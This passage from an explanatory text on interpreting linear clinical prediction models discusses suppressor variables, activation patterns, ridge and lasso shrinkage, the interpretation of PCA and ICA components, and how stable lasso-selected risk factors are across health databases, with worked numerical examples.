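The disease is equally common at every age, so the negative coefficient of age does not mean that growing older protects people. Each extra year also brings 0.5 mmHg of pressure, which adds the 0.02 back. The coefficient compares patients with the same pressure. Of two patients with a pressure of 140, the 40-year-old is 20 mmHg above the typical value for that age and the 70-year-old only 5. The model correctly gives the younger patient 1.8 times the odds of disease.

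Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give a similar example with a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A clinician who sees a coefficient for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the disease, and one who knows that it does not may wrongly decide that the model is untrustworthy. Removing sex from the formula for the sake of fairness would do harm, because the predicted risks would then include the marker's normal difference between the sexes.

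### The activation pattern

The remedy that Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 is to look at how each predictor varies together with the model's output. The activation pattern of predictor j is

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, output)

or, for all predictors at once, a = Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the predictors and w is the list of weights. In the two-predictor example the output x₁ − x₂ equals s. The covariance of x₁ with s is the variance of s. The covariance of x₂ with s is zero, because x₂ is d and d is independent of s. The matrix gives the same answer. If s and d both have a variance of 1, x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1, so the pattern is 2 − 1 = 1 for x₁ and 1 − 1 = 0 for x₂. Age gets zero in the blood pressure example for the same reason.

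Haufe and colleagues call a model that extracts the signal from the measurements a backward model, and one that describes how the signal produces the measurements a forward model. The activation pattern converts a backward model into a forward model. A surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs the forward model, because it shows where a function originates. For a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, only the accuracy of the extraction matters, whatever the weights look like.

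The pattern can be calculated for the surgical model too. The table uses the standardised coefficients and the same correlation of 0.5 between age and creatinine, with pressure assumed to be uncorrelated with the other variables. It also includes urea, another waste product, on the assumption that the lasso dropped it. Urea has a correlation of 0.8 with creatinine and 0.4 with age.

| Predictor | Standardised coefficient | Activation pattern |
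|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Systolic pressure | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Creatinine | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Urea (dropped) | 0 | 0.52 |

Urea has a larger activation pattern than pressure, although the model never uses urea. The pattern measures how a variable varies with predicted risk, and patients with high urea tend to get high predicted risks.

The definition uses the model's output rather than the patients' outcomes because, as Gjølbye and colleagues explain, using the outcomes would explain the task and not the model. For an ordinary unpenalised regression, both choices give the same pattern. Least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with every predictor in the training data, so a predictor's covariance with the output equals its covariance with the outcome. In logistic regression, the same holds for the predicted probability. The activation pattern then contains only each predictor's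 separate association with the outcome, which an analyst could calculate without fitting a model.

Neuroimaging researchers have adopted the transformation. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to a classifier's weights before interpreting them physiologically. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* uses the covariance of each brain connection with predicted age.

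### Two identical predictors

Suppose the surgical dataset contains creatinine twice, because two hospital systems both exported it, and its total standardised effect is 0.40. The prediction depends only on the sum of the two coefficients, b₁ + b₂, so the pairs (0.20, 0.20), (0.40, 0) and (100.40, −100) all give the same predictions, and ordinary regression cannot distinguish between them. Regularisation penalties differ in how they treat these pairs.

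Ridge charges for the squares, and

b₁² + b₂² = (b₁ + b₂)²/2 + (b₁ − b₂)²/2

For any given sum of the two coefficients, the ridge penalty is smallest when they are equal, so ridge assigns 0.20 to each. The lasso penalty, |b₁| + |b₂|, is 0.40 for every split of 0.40 in which neither coefficient is negative. The lasso therefore has no unique solution, and the software returns whichever one its algorithm reaches, which can depend on the order of the columns. In the elastic net, the squared part of the penalty makes the equal split the only solution.

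Both results can mislead a reader. With ten copies of creatinine, ridge would give each a coefficient of about 0.04, and all ten would rank far below systolic pressure although creatinine matters as much as before. (Ridge also shrinks the combined effect less, because spreading it over more columns reduces the penalty.) With the lasso, a zero for the second copy is not evidence that the copy is uninformative. The activation pattern has the advantage of being the same for both copies however the model splits the coefficient.

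Patient records rarely contain exact copies of a variable, but near-copies are common. The lasso then usually has a unique solution, but tiny differences in the sample can decide which variables it selects. Resampling experiments have measured how often this selection changes. Huber and colleagues add that the penalty may drop a cause and keep its consequence, and that avoiding this requires causal knowledge of the field.

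### Shrinkage

Penalised coefficients are also biased towards zero by design. In linear regression with a single standardised predictor whose unpenalised coefficient is b, ridge minimises (β − b)² + λβ², which gives β = b / (1 + λ). The lasso minimises (β − b)² + λ|β|, which moves b towards zero by λ/2 and stops at zero. With λ = 0.2, both methods turn 0.60 into 0.50. A coefficient of 0.30 becomes 0.25 under ridge and 0.20 under the lasso, and one of 0.06 becomes 0.05 under ridge and zero under the lasso. If the predictors are uncorrelated, ridge preserves the relative sizes of their coefficients, but the lasso changes the ratio of the two largest here from 2 to 2.5.

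The bias from ridge can make predictions more accurate. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.30 and the unpenalised estimate has a standard error of 0.30, so its average squared error is 0.09. Ridge with λ = 1 halves the estimate, which then averages 0.15, but the average squared error falls to 0.045, half from bias and half from the remaining scatter. An analyst who wants accurate predictions should accept this bias, but a reader who takes the published 0.15 as the strength of the association will understate it by half. The best amount of shrinkage also falls as the sample grows, so two studies of the same kind of patient can publish different coefficients merely because one was larger.

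Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, respond to this by keeping only the relative values of the weights and discarding their overall size, which depends on the scale of the data and on the penalty. They reason that overall size does not affect predictive power. That is true of a classifier that only returns a label, but not of a risk model. Halving every coefficient in the surgical model would leave the ranking of predictors unchanged but lower the 80-year-old's predicted risk from 46% to 25%.

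Shrinkage also interferes with how suppressors cancel disturbances. In the two-predictor example with variances of 1, ridge with λ = 1 gives weights of 0.4 and −0.2 instead of 1 and −1. The output is 0.4s + 0.2d, which still contains some of the disturbance, and the activation pattern of x₂ is 0.2. This pattern is correct, because the output varies with d. The pattern is zero in the unpenalised model, but many explainable baselines are penalised. The lasso with λ = 0.2 gives weights of 0.8 and −0.7, and drops x₂ only when λ reaches two thirds. A short list of predictors can therefore still include a suppressor, as Wilming and colleagues warn.

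### Tests with known answers

On real patient data, nobody knows which predictors an explanation should pick out, so Wilming and colleagues generated data for which they did know. They made 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 64 pixels. A signal that distinguished the two classes occupied the upper left and lower left of the image, and a disturbance occupied the upper left and upper right. Pixels in the upper right contained no information about the class, but they could help a model remove the disturbance from the upper left. The researchers fitted unpenalised logistic regressions to 800 images from each dataset, and these were almost perfectly accurate when the signal was strong.

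They then scored explanation methods on how well each ranked the signal pixels above the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The activation pattern scored close to 1. The raw weights gave substantial importance to the upper right corner. So did SHAP, which had a middling score, and LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it and scored about 0.6. In a harder version, where the signal appeared only in the corner it shared with the disturbance, the failures were worse.

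The scoring favoured the activation pattern because Wilming and colleagues require an important predictor to be statistically associated with the outcome, and the activation pattern estimates that association in data like these. The experiment is good evidence that the popular methods measure something else, but weaker evidence that what they measure is useless. Wilming and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice, and they recommend simulations with realistic data for each application.

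In their mathematical paper, Wilming and colleagues explain the failures with a formula for each method. The usual version of SHAP gives the suppressor its weight times its value, which equals the contribution calculated for the surgical patient when the average is zero. The observational version, which accounts for correlation, also gives the suppressor a non-zero value, which depends on x₁ as well. A common check on explanations is to delete a predictor and see whether accuracy falls, but this does not expose the suppressor because deleting it lowers accuracy. The activation pattern gives the suppressor exactly zero, as do three other methods that use the correlations in the training data.

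Gjølbye and colleagues extend activation patterns to non-linear models by approximating the model with a linear one near a single case, then calculating the pattern from similar cases in the training data. In tests on 40,000 artificial images and 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions, the method generally outperformed the other explanation methods. But when the shapes in the images moved around on a background of correlated noise, it did no better than simple edge detectors that ignore the model. It also needs representative training data close to the case it explains.

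In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing the correlations between predictors before fitting would prevent misleading explanations. They combined five such transformations with 16 explanation methods. Several improved the explanations, some nearly to the level of uncorrelated data, though the gains varied by method. In the two-predictor problem, only one transformation reduced the suppressor's weight to zero. It replaces each predictor with the part that the others cannot predict, and Clark and colleagues show that this result does not extend to more predictors. They conclude that decorrelating offers no fundamental protection, because mixing predictors can also blend signal with noise.

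### In defence of the coefficients

The coefficients still describe the model correctly. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* distinguishes the evidence taken from a model from a person's interpretation of that evidence. The weights 1 and −1 are complete evidence, and the error comes only from interpreting a large weight as a sign that a feature is related to the disease.

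A suppressor's weight is useful because it describes how the model behaves. If a clerk enters a patient's age as 70 instead of 40, the blood pressure model lowers the log-odds by 0.6, and the hospital can tell only from the coefficient that age must be right. The coefficient's correction of 0.02 per year also depends on typical pressure rising by 0.5 mmHg per year, so the model may go wrong in a hospital where most older patients take drugs that lower blood pressure. The activation pattern is zero for age, so someone who looked only at the pattern would have no reason to check. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging, though they consider it insufficient without knowledge of the training data.

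The weight on age also reflects a real relationship among patients. Age is unrelated to the disease in the whole population, but among people with the same blood pressure, younger ones are at higher risk. Wilming and colleagues recognise such conditional relationships but think they can be of little interest in practice. That is hard to accept for clinical prediction, where the doctor usually already has the blood pressure reading and wants to know what age adds.

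### What the activation pattern cannot show

The activation pattern cannot reproduce the model's predictions. In the two-predictor example, using its values, 1 and 0, as weights would give x₁, which still contains the disturbance. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli*, a methods paper that recommends the transformation for interpreting brain recordings, advises against using the transformed model to predict new responses.

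The pattern also cannot show what the model would do if one input changed. Raising x₂ by one unit while holding x₁ fixed lowers the output by one, although the pattern value for x₂ is zero. Changing a surgical patient's urea does not change the predicted risk, although the pattern value for urea is 0.52. The coefficient is needed to determine how the prediction responds to a corrected laboratory value.

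Changing one input alone changes the model's output, but if the disturbance d rises by one unit, x₁ and x₂ both rise and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues use a variant of this example to question what it means to say that a model "uses" a predictor. They add that in their examples, intervening on either predictor would not affect the outcome, because the outcome helps to produce x₁ and not the other way round. Even a predictor with a large activation pattern may therefore be a symptom, and treating it would not treat the disease. Neither the weight nor the activation pattern supports a causal interpretation, though reviewers find such interpretations in published studies.

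The pattern is one list for the whole population and does not explain an individual's risk. Calculating it requires patient data. A reader who has only the published coefficients would also need the covariance matrix, which has 1,275 separate entries for 50 predictors. Kia and colleagues note that the matrix is hard to estimate from small samples.

### The call for formal definitions

Haufe and colleagues conclude that the field has built explanation methods without first defining what a correct explanation is. They want researchers to find out what users need to know, turn that into a formal requirement, design a method to meet it, and check the method by mathematical analysis and on data with known answers. As a minimum requirement, they propose the statistical association property, which holds that if a method marks a predictor as important, that predictor must be associated with the outcome.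 They apply this to simple models too, and argue that nobody can interpret even a linear model unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose. They acknowledge that a model with few predictors leaves less to investigate.

The argument is persuasive about weights but less so about the property itself. Gjølbye and colleagues use a toy problem in which the class depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Neither of the two measurements carrying the signals is associated with the class on its own, but together they determine it once the disturbance is removed. Under a strict test of one predictor at a time, both would count as unimportant. Some researchers hope to discover new associations with explanation methods. Haufe and colleagues doubt that current methods can do this reliably, but they give the example of a disease that depends on an interaction between several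 genes, and such a test could miss those genes.

The conclusion depends on the formal definition used. Kia and colleagues define the interpretability of a linear model as the cosine of the angle between its weights and the ideal weights, averaged over repeated samples. They define the ideal weights for the noise-free case, where a model with weights of 1 and −1 in the two-predictor example would get a perfect score. Yet reading those weights as importance violates the statistical association property.

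## What principal and independent components can explain

When analysts fit the regression to principal or independent components instead of the measurements themselves, each coefficient belongs to a mixture of measurements, and a reader can't relate "0.6 per unit of component 1" to the patient. The analysts first have to convert the coefficients on the components back into coefficients on the measurements, which is an exact calculation. If they also call a component "kidney function" or "immune response", they need evidence from outside the model to justify the name.

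### Mapping the weights back

Take creatinine and urea from the surgical data, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.8. A component is a weighted sum of the two,

z = v₁ × creatinine + v₂ × urea

and PCA requires v₁² + v₂² = 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give a larger variance. The variance of z is then

v₁² + v₂² + 2 × 0.8 × v₁v₂ = 1 + 1.6v₁v₂

which is largest when the weights are equal. Each is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the variance is 1.8. The second component must be uncorrelated with the first, so its weights are 0.71 and −0.71 and its variance is 0.2. The first component is high when both waste products are high, and it captures 90% of the total variance of 2. The second compares one with the other.

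Suppose the analyst keeps only the first component and the logistic regression gives it a coefficient of 0.6. Substituting the weights gives

0.6 × (0.71 × creatinine + 0.71 × urea) = 0.42 × creatinine + 0.42 × urea

Dividing by creatinine's standard deviation of 0.4 gives 1.06 per mg/dL. A patient who is two standard deviations above the mean for creatinine and one above for urea gets contributions of 0.85 from creatinine and 0.42 from urea, which add up to 1.27, the same as 0.6 times the patient's value on the component.

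With more components, each measurement's coefficient is found by multiplying each component's coefficient by the measurement's loading on that component, then adding the products. If the analyst also keeps the second component, with a coefficient of 0.5, creatinine's coefficient becomes 0.42 + 0.35 = 0.78 (summed before rounding) and urea's becomes 0.42 − 0.35 = 0.07.

Salih regards PCA as an obstacle to explanation. In his example, ten features become five components, which have no units and spread each feature's influence over several components, so he thinks it is hard to say precisely how a feature contributes to the outcome. Where explanation matters more than performance, he would rather select features, guided by clinical knowledge. The sum above resolves both problems by turning the five component coefficients into ten coefficients in the original units. Those ten and an intercept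 also take less space to print than the 50 loadings. Both problems remain in a study that does not convert its component coefficients back to the original features.

PCA can give a misleading explanation even after its coefficients are mapped back to the original variables. The one-component model gives creatinine and urea equal weights because they are correlated with each other, whatever their relation to death. If the true coefficients were 0.85 for creatinine and zero for urea, the regression on the first component would give a coefficient of roughly 0.6, which maps back to 0.42 each. A reader would wrongly conclude that urea matters as much as creatinine.

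The mapping also depends on conventions that papers may not state. Some software rescales every component to a standard deviation of one, in which case a coefficient of 0.6 maps back to 0.32. Some tables print loadings as correlations between measurement and component, which are 0.95 here, and a reader who multiplied 0.95 by 0.6 would wrongly get 0.57.

### The direction that PCA can discard

PCA does not use the outcome, so it can also discard the part of the data that predicts the outcome. Suppose the risk of death depends on how high urea is relative to creatinine, and the log-odds contain 0.5 × urea − 0.5 × creatinine. Patients for whom this difference is two standard deviations above average have 1.9 times the odds of an average patient. All of this information is in the second component. Analysts commonly keep enough components to explain 90% of the variance, which here would mean keeping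 only the first, and the model would give every patient the same risk.

Tjoa and Guan call the component with the most variance "roughly the most informative feature". It is the most informative about the measurements, but not necessarily about the disease. *A comparison of principal component regression and genomic REML for genomic prediction* warns against excluding components just because they explain little variance, since they may carry predictive information. In that study's genetic data, ignoring the outcome did not reduce accuracy, though the best number of components varied considerably between datasets and traits.

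*Abnormal pattern of brain glucose metabolism in Parkinson's disease* (2019) shows both the mapping and the value of smaller components. Meles, Renken and colleagues used PET scans, which measure how much glucose each part of the brain consumes, from Dutch, Italian and Spanish groups of about 20 patients and 20 healthy controls each. For each country, they ran PCA on the scans, kept the five or six components that explained half the variance, and used stepwise logistic regression to choose the ones that best separated patients from controls. They then multiplied each chosen component by its coefficient, added the results to get a weight for every point in the brain, and drew the weights over an anatomical scan. A neurologist can read the resulting map, which shows that metabolism in Parkinson's disease is relatively high in the thalamus, putamen, pons, cerebellum and motor cortex, and relatively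 low in parts of the frontal, parietal and occipital cortex.

The regression selected the first two components in the Dutch and Italian data and the first three in the Spanish data. When Meles and colleagues used the first component alone, as earlier researchers had, accuracy was lower in seven of ten comparisons. In the Dutch pattern, adding the second component, which explained only 10% of the variance, raised the area under the ROC curve for separating Spanish patients from controls from 0.78 to 0.87.

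### Sign, scale and order in ICA

Independent component analysis starts from the model

X = AS

In a brain recording, each row of X is an electrode and each column a moment in time. Each row of S is a hidden source, and the mixing matrix A contains the strength with which each source reaches each electrode. The analyst knows only X. Suppose a brain rhythm s₁ and an eye blink s₂ reach two electrodes as

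x₁ = s₁ + 0.5s₂

x₂ = 0.5s₁ + s₂

Solving for the rhythm gives s₁ = 1.33x₁ − 0.67x₂. If a regression gives s₁ a coefficient of 0.6, the coefficients on the electrodes are 0.80 and −0.40. The second electrode gets a negative weight, although the rhythm reaches it with a positive sign, because the model uses it to subtract the blink, like a suppressor variable. The first column of A (1 and 0.5) shows where the rhythm appears on the scalp, much as an activation pattern does. If the predictor is the source's power, as in many studies of brain recordings, its coefficient cannot be converted to one coefficient per electrode, because power involves squares.

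The model does not determine the sign, scale or order of the sources. Reversing the signs of a source and its column in A leaves X unchanged, because (−1) × (−1) = 1. Doubling a source and halving its column also leaves X unchanged, as does reordering the sources together with their columns.

Reversing the sign of the rhythm makes the source −1.33x₁ + 0.67x₂. The regression then gives it a coefficient of −0.6, and the product is again 0.80x₁ − 0.40x₂, so every patient's prediction is unchanged. A negative coefficient on a component therefore cannot be interpreted until the study shows which measurements rise with that component, and two studies that report opposite signs may agree completely. Doubling the source halves its coefficient to 0.3, so component coefficients, like those of ordinary predictors, can be compared only when the components are on a common scale.

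PCA shares only one of ICA's ambiguities, that of sign. Sompairac, Nazarov and colleagues (2019), in *Independent Component Analysis for Unraveling the Complexity of Cancer Omics Datasets*, explain that PCA has one best solution, whose components rank by variance, while ICA has no natural ranking and its result depends on the algorithm's starting point. They settle the scale by convention, giving one set of vectors a length of one. The sign also affects how clinicians read PCA scores. In *Distinct and shared multimodal neuroimaging patterns in clinical frontotemporal dementia syndromes*, patients with low scores on the first component did worse on cognitive tests. With the sign reversed, the same finding would link high scores to worse results. Activation patterns can have the same problem, so Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in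 the Human Brain*, used only their absolute size.

### Naming a component

The first component of creatinine and urea could be named "kidney function", although dehydration also raises urea. Names for components with hundreds of loadings are much harder to check. *Reproducible analysis of disease space via principal components* warns that interpretation can be subjective and affected by unconscious bias. The software it describes shuffles the data to test whether loadings are larger than expected by chance. This test can show that a measurement belongs to a component, but the name still needs clinical or biological evidence. According to *Enter the Matrix*, PCA may also mix signals from several biological processes in one component, in which case no single name would be correct.

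Evidence can support one interpretation of a component's name but not another. The Parkinson's pattern clearly distinguishes patients from healthy people, and Meles and colleagues found no raised scores in eight patients with multiple system atrophy, a disease with similar symptoms. The pattern was less successful as a measure of severity. Scores on the Dutch pattern rose with motor symptoms among the Italian patients (a correlation of 0.35) but not among the Spanish patients (−0.01), who were on medication during the scan. Scores also rose with age in some cohorts, and other research has found the pattern in progressive supranuclear palsy, another movement disorder.

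Studies of gene expression, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, can test the names given to components against databases of genes with known functions. Nazarov, Wienecke-Baldacchino and colleagues (2019) did this for melanoma, a skin cancer, in *Deconvolution of transcriptomes and miRNomes by independent component analysis*. They extracted 80 components from 472 tumour samples and 16,579 genes. Each component has a weight for every gene and a level of activity in every patient, and the activity levels are the predictors. For each component, the researchers listed the genes with unusually large weights and tested whether a known group, such as genes involved in cell division, appeared in the list more often than expected by chance. They reversed the signs of components where necessary so that the genes supporting the name had positive weights.

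Some of the names have strong support. The genes of one component suggested B cells, a type of immune cell, and the component's weights also resembled the gene activity that other researchers had measured in single B cells. Another component matched keratinocytes, the main cells of the outer skin. It was high in most primary tumours, which grow in the skin, and low in most metastases.

Eleven components were individually associated with survival, and Nazarov and colleagues combined them into a risk score. For each component, they multiplied the patient's standardised activity by the log hazard ratio from a Cox regression and by a measure of the component's stability, then added the products. In 44 new patients, whose samples had been measured with a different technology, higher scores were again associated with earlier death. The score is a weighted sum, so anyone with the component values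 can calculate each component's contribution for each patient. But the researchers could link the genes of only eight components to a biological process. The other three had too few prominent genes for the test, although two of those varied across the samples as immune components did.

Readers cannot tell from a component's name, even a well-supported one, whether a high value means higher or lower risk. Two of the survival components were connected with melanocytes, the pigment cells in which melanoma begins, but one raised the risk and the other lowered it. A reader who saw "melanocyte component" in a table of coefficients would need the gene weights to know what a high value meant. Each hazard ratio also came from a regression on that component alone, so the score may count information shared by correlated immune components more than once.

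### Whether the components come back

Naming a component is of little use if the component does not reappear when the analysis is repeated. ICA can give different components on the same data because the algorithm starts from random values. Icasso therefore runs ICA many times, groups similar components from different runs, and reports the centre of each group. Its stability index is the average absolute correlation between components within a group minus their average correlation with components outside it. A component that was identical in every run and uncorrelated with all others would score 1.

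In *Determining the optimal number of independent components for reproducible transcriptomic data analysis*, Kairov, Cantini and colleagues (2017) applied Icasso to 37 cancer datasets with 13,027 samples, running ICA more than 100,000 times and varying the number of components from 2 to 100. With more components, a larger share were unstable, and many depended on one to three genes. With too few, separate signals merged. In a large breast cancer dataset, a general immune component appeared when there were four components, and from about 30 onwards it split into parts for T cells, B cells and myeloid cells. "Immune response" and "T cells" may therefore be names for the same signal at different settings, so researchers have to justify the number of components as well as the names.

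Repeated runs on the same patients give little evidence about new patients. Kairov and colleagues therefore compared six breast cancer datasets and found that the components most stable across runs were also the most likely to reappear in other datasets. Ranking the components by the variance they explained did not predict which would reappear.

In *Assessing reproducibility of matrix factorization methods in independent transcriptomes*, Cantini, Kairov and colleagues (2019) compared methods on 14 colorectal, 8 breast and 4 ovarian cancer datasets, analysing each dataset separately. They matched two components from different datasets if each was the other's closest counterpart. In the colorectal data, 65 components (about 7%) from independent component analysis with repeated runs had no match in any other dataset, compared with 173 (about 18%) from principal component analysis and 129 from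 non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative weights. The first three principal components recurred across datasets, but the later ones mostly did not.

The result favours ICA over PCA for explanation, with some reservations. The researchers were testing their own procedure. Their matching rule has no minimum correlation, so a match can be weak. The four ovarian datasets contain the same 418 samples measured on four platforms, so they test the measurement technology more than the biology.

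Stability matters much less for prediction than for interpretation. In the melanoma study, averaging 1,000 runs of ICA raised the accuracy of telling primary tumours from metastases only from 0.868 to 0.871 but made the gene weights much more reproducible. Even then, only 49 of the 80 components passed the stability threshold. Nazarov and colleagues conclude that the repeated runs are optional for classifying patients but necessary for interpreting components. Researchers who report only accuracy therefore have no reason to do them.

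The Italian and Spanish Parkinson's patterns also differed, and their weights across 30 brain regions had a correlation of only 0.30. Yet when Meles and colleagues used both patterns to score the two groups of Dutch participants, the scores had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. The patterns put people in a similar order, even though a neurologist might describe them differently. Some of the difference between the patterns may be real, since the Italian patients were newly diagnosed and the Spanish patients had been ill for an average of 13 years.

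Principal components can also change order between samples. With two standardised predictors, the component variances are 1 + r and 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the predictors. If r is 0.05 in one hospital, the first component is the sum of the predictors. If r is −0.05 in another, the first component is their difference. The correlations hardly differ, but "component 1" means something different in each hospital. *Validation in Principal Components Analysis Applied to EEG Data* warns that bootstrap intervals for a PCA will be misleading unless they allow for components being reflected, stretched or rotated between resamples.

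### Artefacts in PCA

A component can recur reliably and still have a misleading interpretation. Elhaik (2022), in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, showed this using red, green, blue and black, each represented by three numbers, with black equally far from the other three. With equal numbers of each colour, a plot of the first two components shows black in the middle. When Elhaik changed only the number of samples of each colour, black moved close to blue in one mixture, to red in another and to green in a third. A researcher could have drawn a different conclusion about black's origins from each plot. Elhaik got similarly contradictory results from human genetic data by changing the sizes of the population samples.

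Elhaik concludes that geneticists must not use PCA and that between 32,000 and 216,000 genetic studies need re-evaluation. His examples concern plots that researchers interpret as population history, and they do not show that a regression on components predicts badly. They do apply to naming components, because a hospital with many dialysis patients will get different components from one with few, even if the disease works identically in both.

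Another artefact arises when recordings change gradually over time or space. PCA of such data gives wave-shaped components even if nothing in the recordings oscillates, as Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discussing work by Maxwell Shinn. A clinician could easily mistake one of these components for a brain rhythm. Dyer and Kording also draw three very different datasets, including one shaped like a dinosaur, that have identical principal components. They think methods with other assumptions, including ICA, can fit such data better, but warn that more flexible methods can also find structure that isn't there.

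### Linear models on embeddings

In 2025 and 2026 researchers also fitted linear classifiers to the output of medical foundation models, large networks trained on many images or records for general use. The network turns a chest X-ray, for example, into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a logistic regression predicts the diagnosis from that list. Tjoa and Guan call this technique a linear probe and describe it as a way to test how well the information in one layer of a network predicts the answer. An accurate probe shows that the embedding contains information about the diagnosis in a form that a weighted sum can use.

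Like the surgical model, the regression is linear, and each number's contribution is exact. But the 300th number in an embedding has no unit or clinical name, and the network that produced it is not linear, so no table of loadings can map its coefficient back to the X-ray. Showing which parts of the image mattered requires a post hoc explanation of the network, which the linear model was supposed to make unnecessary.

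The individual coefficients can also be arbitrary. Suppose two numbers in an embedding have coefficients of 0.6 and 0. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives an equally good embedding, in which both coefficients are about 0.42. The predictions stay the same. The ridge penalty does too, since the squared coefficients still sum to 0.36. The lasso penalty rises from 0.60 to 0.85, so the lasso may choose a different model after the rotation. The numbers it selects therefore depend partly on axes that nobody chose for their meaning.

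Directions in the embedding are easier to name than single numbers. Tjoa and Guan describe TCAV, which finds the boundary in a network's layer that separates examples of a concept from other examples. An analyst could do this for fluid around the lungs, or for X-rays taken with a portable machine, and measure how closely each concept's direction aligns with the diagnostic model's coefficients. Alignment is only an association, and sicker patients are more likely to be X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, so even a model that detects illness correctly should show some alignment with the portable-machine concept. Strong alignment would still be a reason to test the model separately on X-rays from portable and fixed machines.

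## Experiments on whether coefficients are stable

The lasso in the surgical example kept creatinine and dropped urea, although the two have a correlation of 0.8. With slightly different patients, it might have kept urea instead. To find out how often such changes happen, researchers fit the same kind of model many times. Some check whether the same predictors return with coefficients of the same sign and size, and others check whether the same patient gets the same predicted risk. A model can do well on one check and badly on the other.

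### How researchers measure stability

The bootstrap, which produces intervals for individual risks, also works for coefficients. The analyst refits the lasso to many bootstrap samples and counts how often it keeps each predictor. That share is the predictor's selection frequency. Suppose the surgical team's analysts start with ten candidate predictors and refit the lasso four times (a real analysis would use hundreds of refits):

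| Refit | Predictors kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | Age, pressure, creatinine |
| 2 | Age, pressure, urea |
| 3 | Age, pressure, creatinine |
| 4 | Age, urea, sodium |

Age has a selection frequency of 100%, pressure 75%, creatinine and urea 50% each, and sodium 25%.

To measure agreement between whole models, the analyst can count the predictors that each pair of models shares. Here two refits share 1.83 of their three predictors on average. Part of that is luck, because two random choices of three predictors from ten would share 0.9 on average. A measure that Sarah Nogueira and colleagues proposed in 2018 corrects for luck:

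Φ = 1 − (average of sₖ² over the K candidates) / [(m/K) × (1 − m/K)]

Here m is the average number of predictors per model, and sₖ² is the variance across refits of a variable that equals 1 when the lasso keeps candidate k and 0 otherwise. In the example the average variance is 0.117 and the denominator is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so Φ is 0.44. Φ would be 1 if the models were identical and about 0 if selection were random. When each model keeps a small fraction of thousands of candidates, almost no overlap is due to chance, and Φ is roughly the average number of predictors that two models share divided by the average model size.

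Analysts can also check signs, by counting the predictors whose coefficients have the same sign in every model that includes them.

Bootstrap samples all come from the same patients, recorded in the same way, so they can't show whether the coefficients would change elsewhere. To test that, researchers have to refit the model on another database.

### Lasso models in seven health databases

Markus, Rijnbeek and Reps (2022), in *Why predicting risk can’t identify ‘risk factors’*, tested on a large scale whether coefficients are stable. They used five American databases, one German and one Japanese, each covering 10 million to 157 million people. Most contained insurance claims. The models predicted nine outcomes over one year, including heart attack, two types of stroke, appendicitis and Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. The US Food and Drug Administration had listed all nine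 as outcomes to watch after COVID-19 vaccination.

Researchers who study the same question often define it differently, so Markus and colleagues varied the definitions too. They used three versions of "the general population" (people with a healthcare visit in 2017, people with a flu vaccination that year, and everyone in the database) and three or four versions of each outcome, such as any recorded diagnosis or only a diagnosis made in hospital. Of the 588 resulting combinations, 457 had enough data to fit a model, which gave about 50 models per outcome. The candidate predictors for each lasso were age in five-year bands, sex, and every condition and drug recorded in the previous year. The researchers randomly sampled two million people from any population larger than that.

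The models ranged from 2 to 1,436 variables. Agreement on the selected variables was poor, with Φ no higher than 0.18 for any outcome, so even in the best case two models for the same outcome shared fewer than a fifth of their variables on average. Agreement was better among the 10 or 25 variables with the largest coefficients, where Φ reached 0.44, the same as for the four invented refits.

The choice of database made the most difference. For heart attack and the more common type of stroke, models from the same database had similar top-ten lists even when the definitions changed. Lists from different databases overlapped little for any outcome. For Guillain–Barré syndrome and encephalomyelitis, which are rare, the lists hardly overlapped even within one database. Outcomes with more cases had more stable models (a correlation of 0.89), though with only nine outcomes the confidence interval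 ran from 0.54 to 0.98.

The signs changed as well. Among variables that appeared in at least three models for an outcome, the share that always had the same sign was 54% for disseminated intravascular coagulation, a clotting disorder, 28% for heart attack and 27% for appendicitis. These percentages make the signs look less stable than they were, because a single model with the opposite sign counts as a change. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of giving a variable the less usual sign. A variable that appears in three models would then keep the same sign 86% of the time, but one that appears in 40 models would do so only 13% of the time. This is probably also why the outcomes with the fewest cases had slightly more consistent signs, since their models seldom contained the same variables.

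Some changes of sign may reflect real differences between databases. Being aged 65 to 69 was among the ten variables the heart attack models selected most often, and its coefficient was positive in some models and negative in others. One database covers people up to 65 and another mostly people over 65. A 65-year-old is among the oldest patients in the first and among the youngest in the second, so both signs could describe the data accurately. A reader who sees only one model could still draw the wrong conclusion about age.

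Comparing models by their variables may also understate how far they agree medically. The list for heart attack contains heart disease, ischaemic heart disease, myocardial disease and vascular disorder, which overlap heavily. If one model uses the first and another the second, this counts as a disagreement in Φ, though a cardiologist might not see one. Markus and colleagues leave this question for later work. They also did not refit any model on a new sample from the same database with the same definitions, so their figures combine random variation with real differences in patients and record-keeping. Both still matter to a reader who wants to know whether a published list of risk factors would hold elsewhere.

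They advise against using lasso models to identify risk factors without checking them in several settings. As an alternative, they suggest testing each variable separately, which avoids the competition between correlated variables but still gives different results in different databases.

### Comparing penalties

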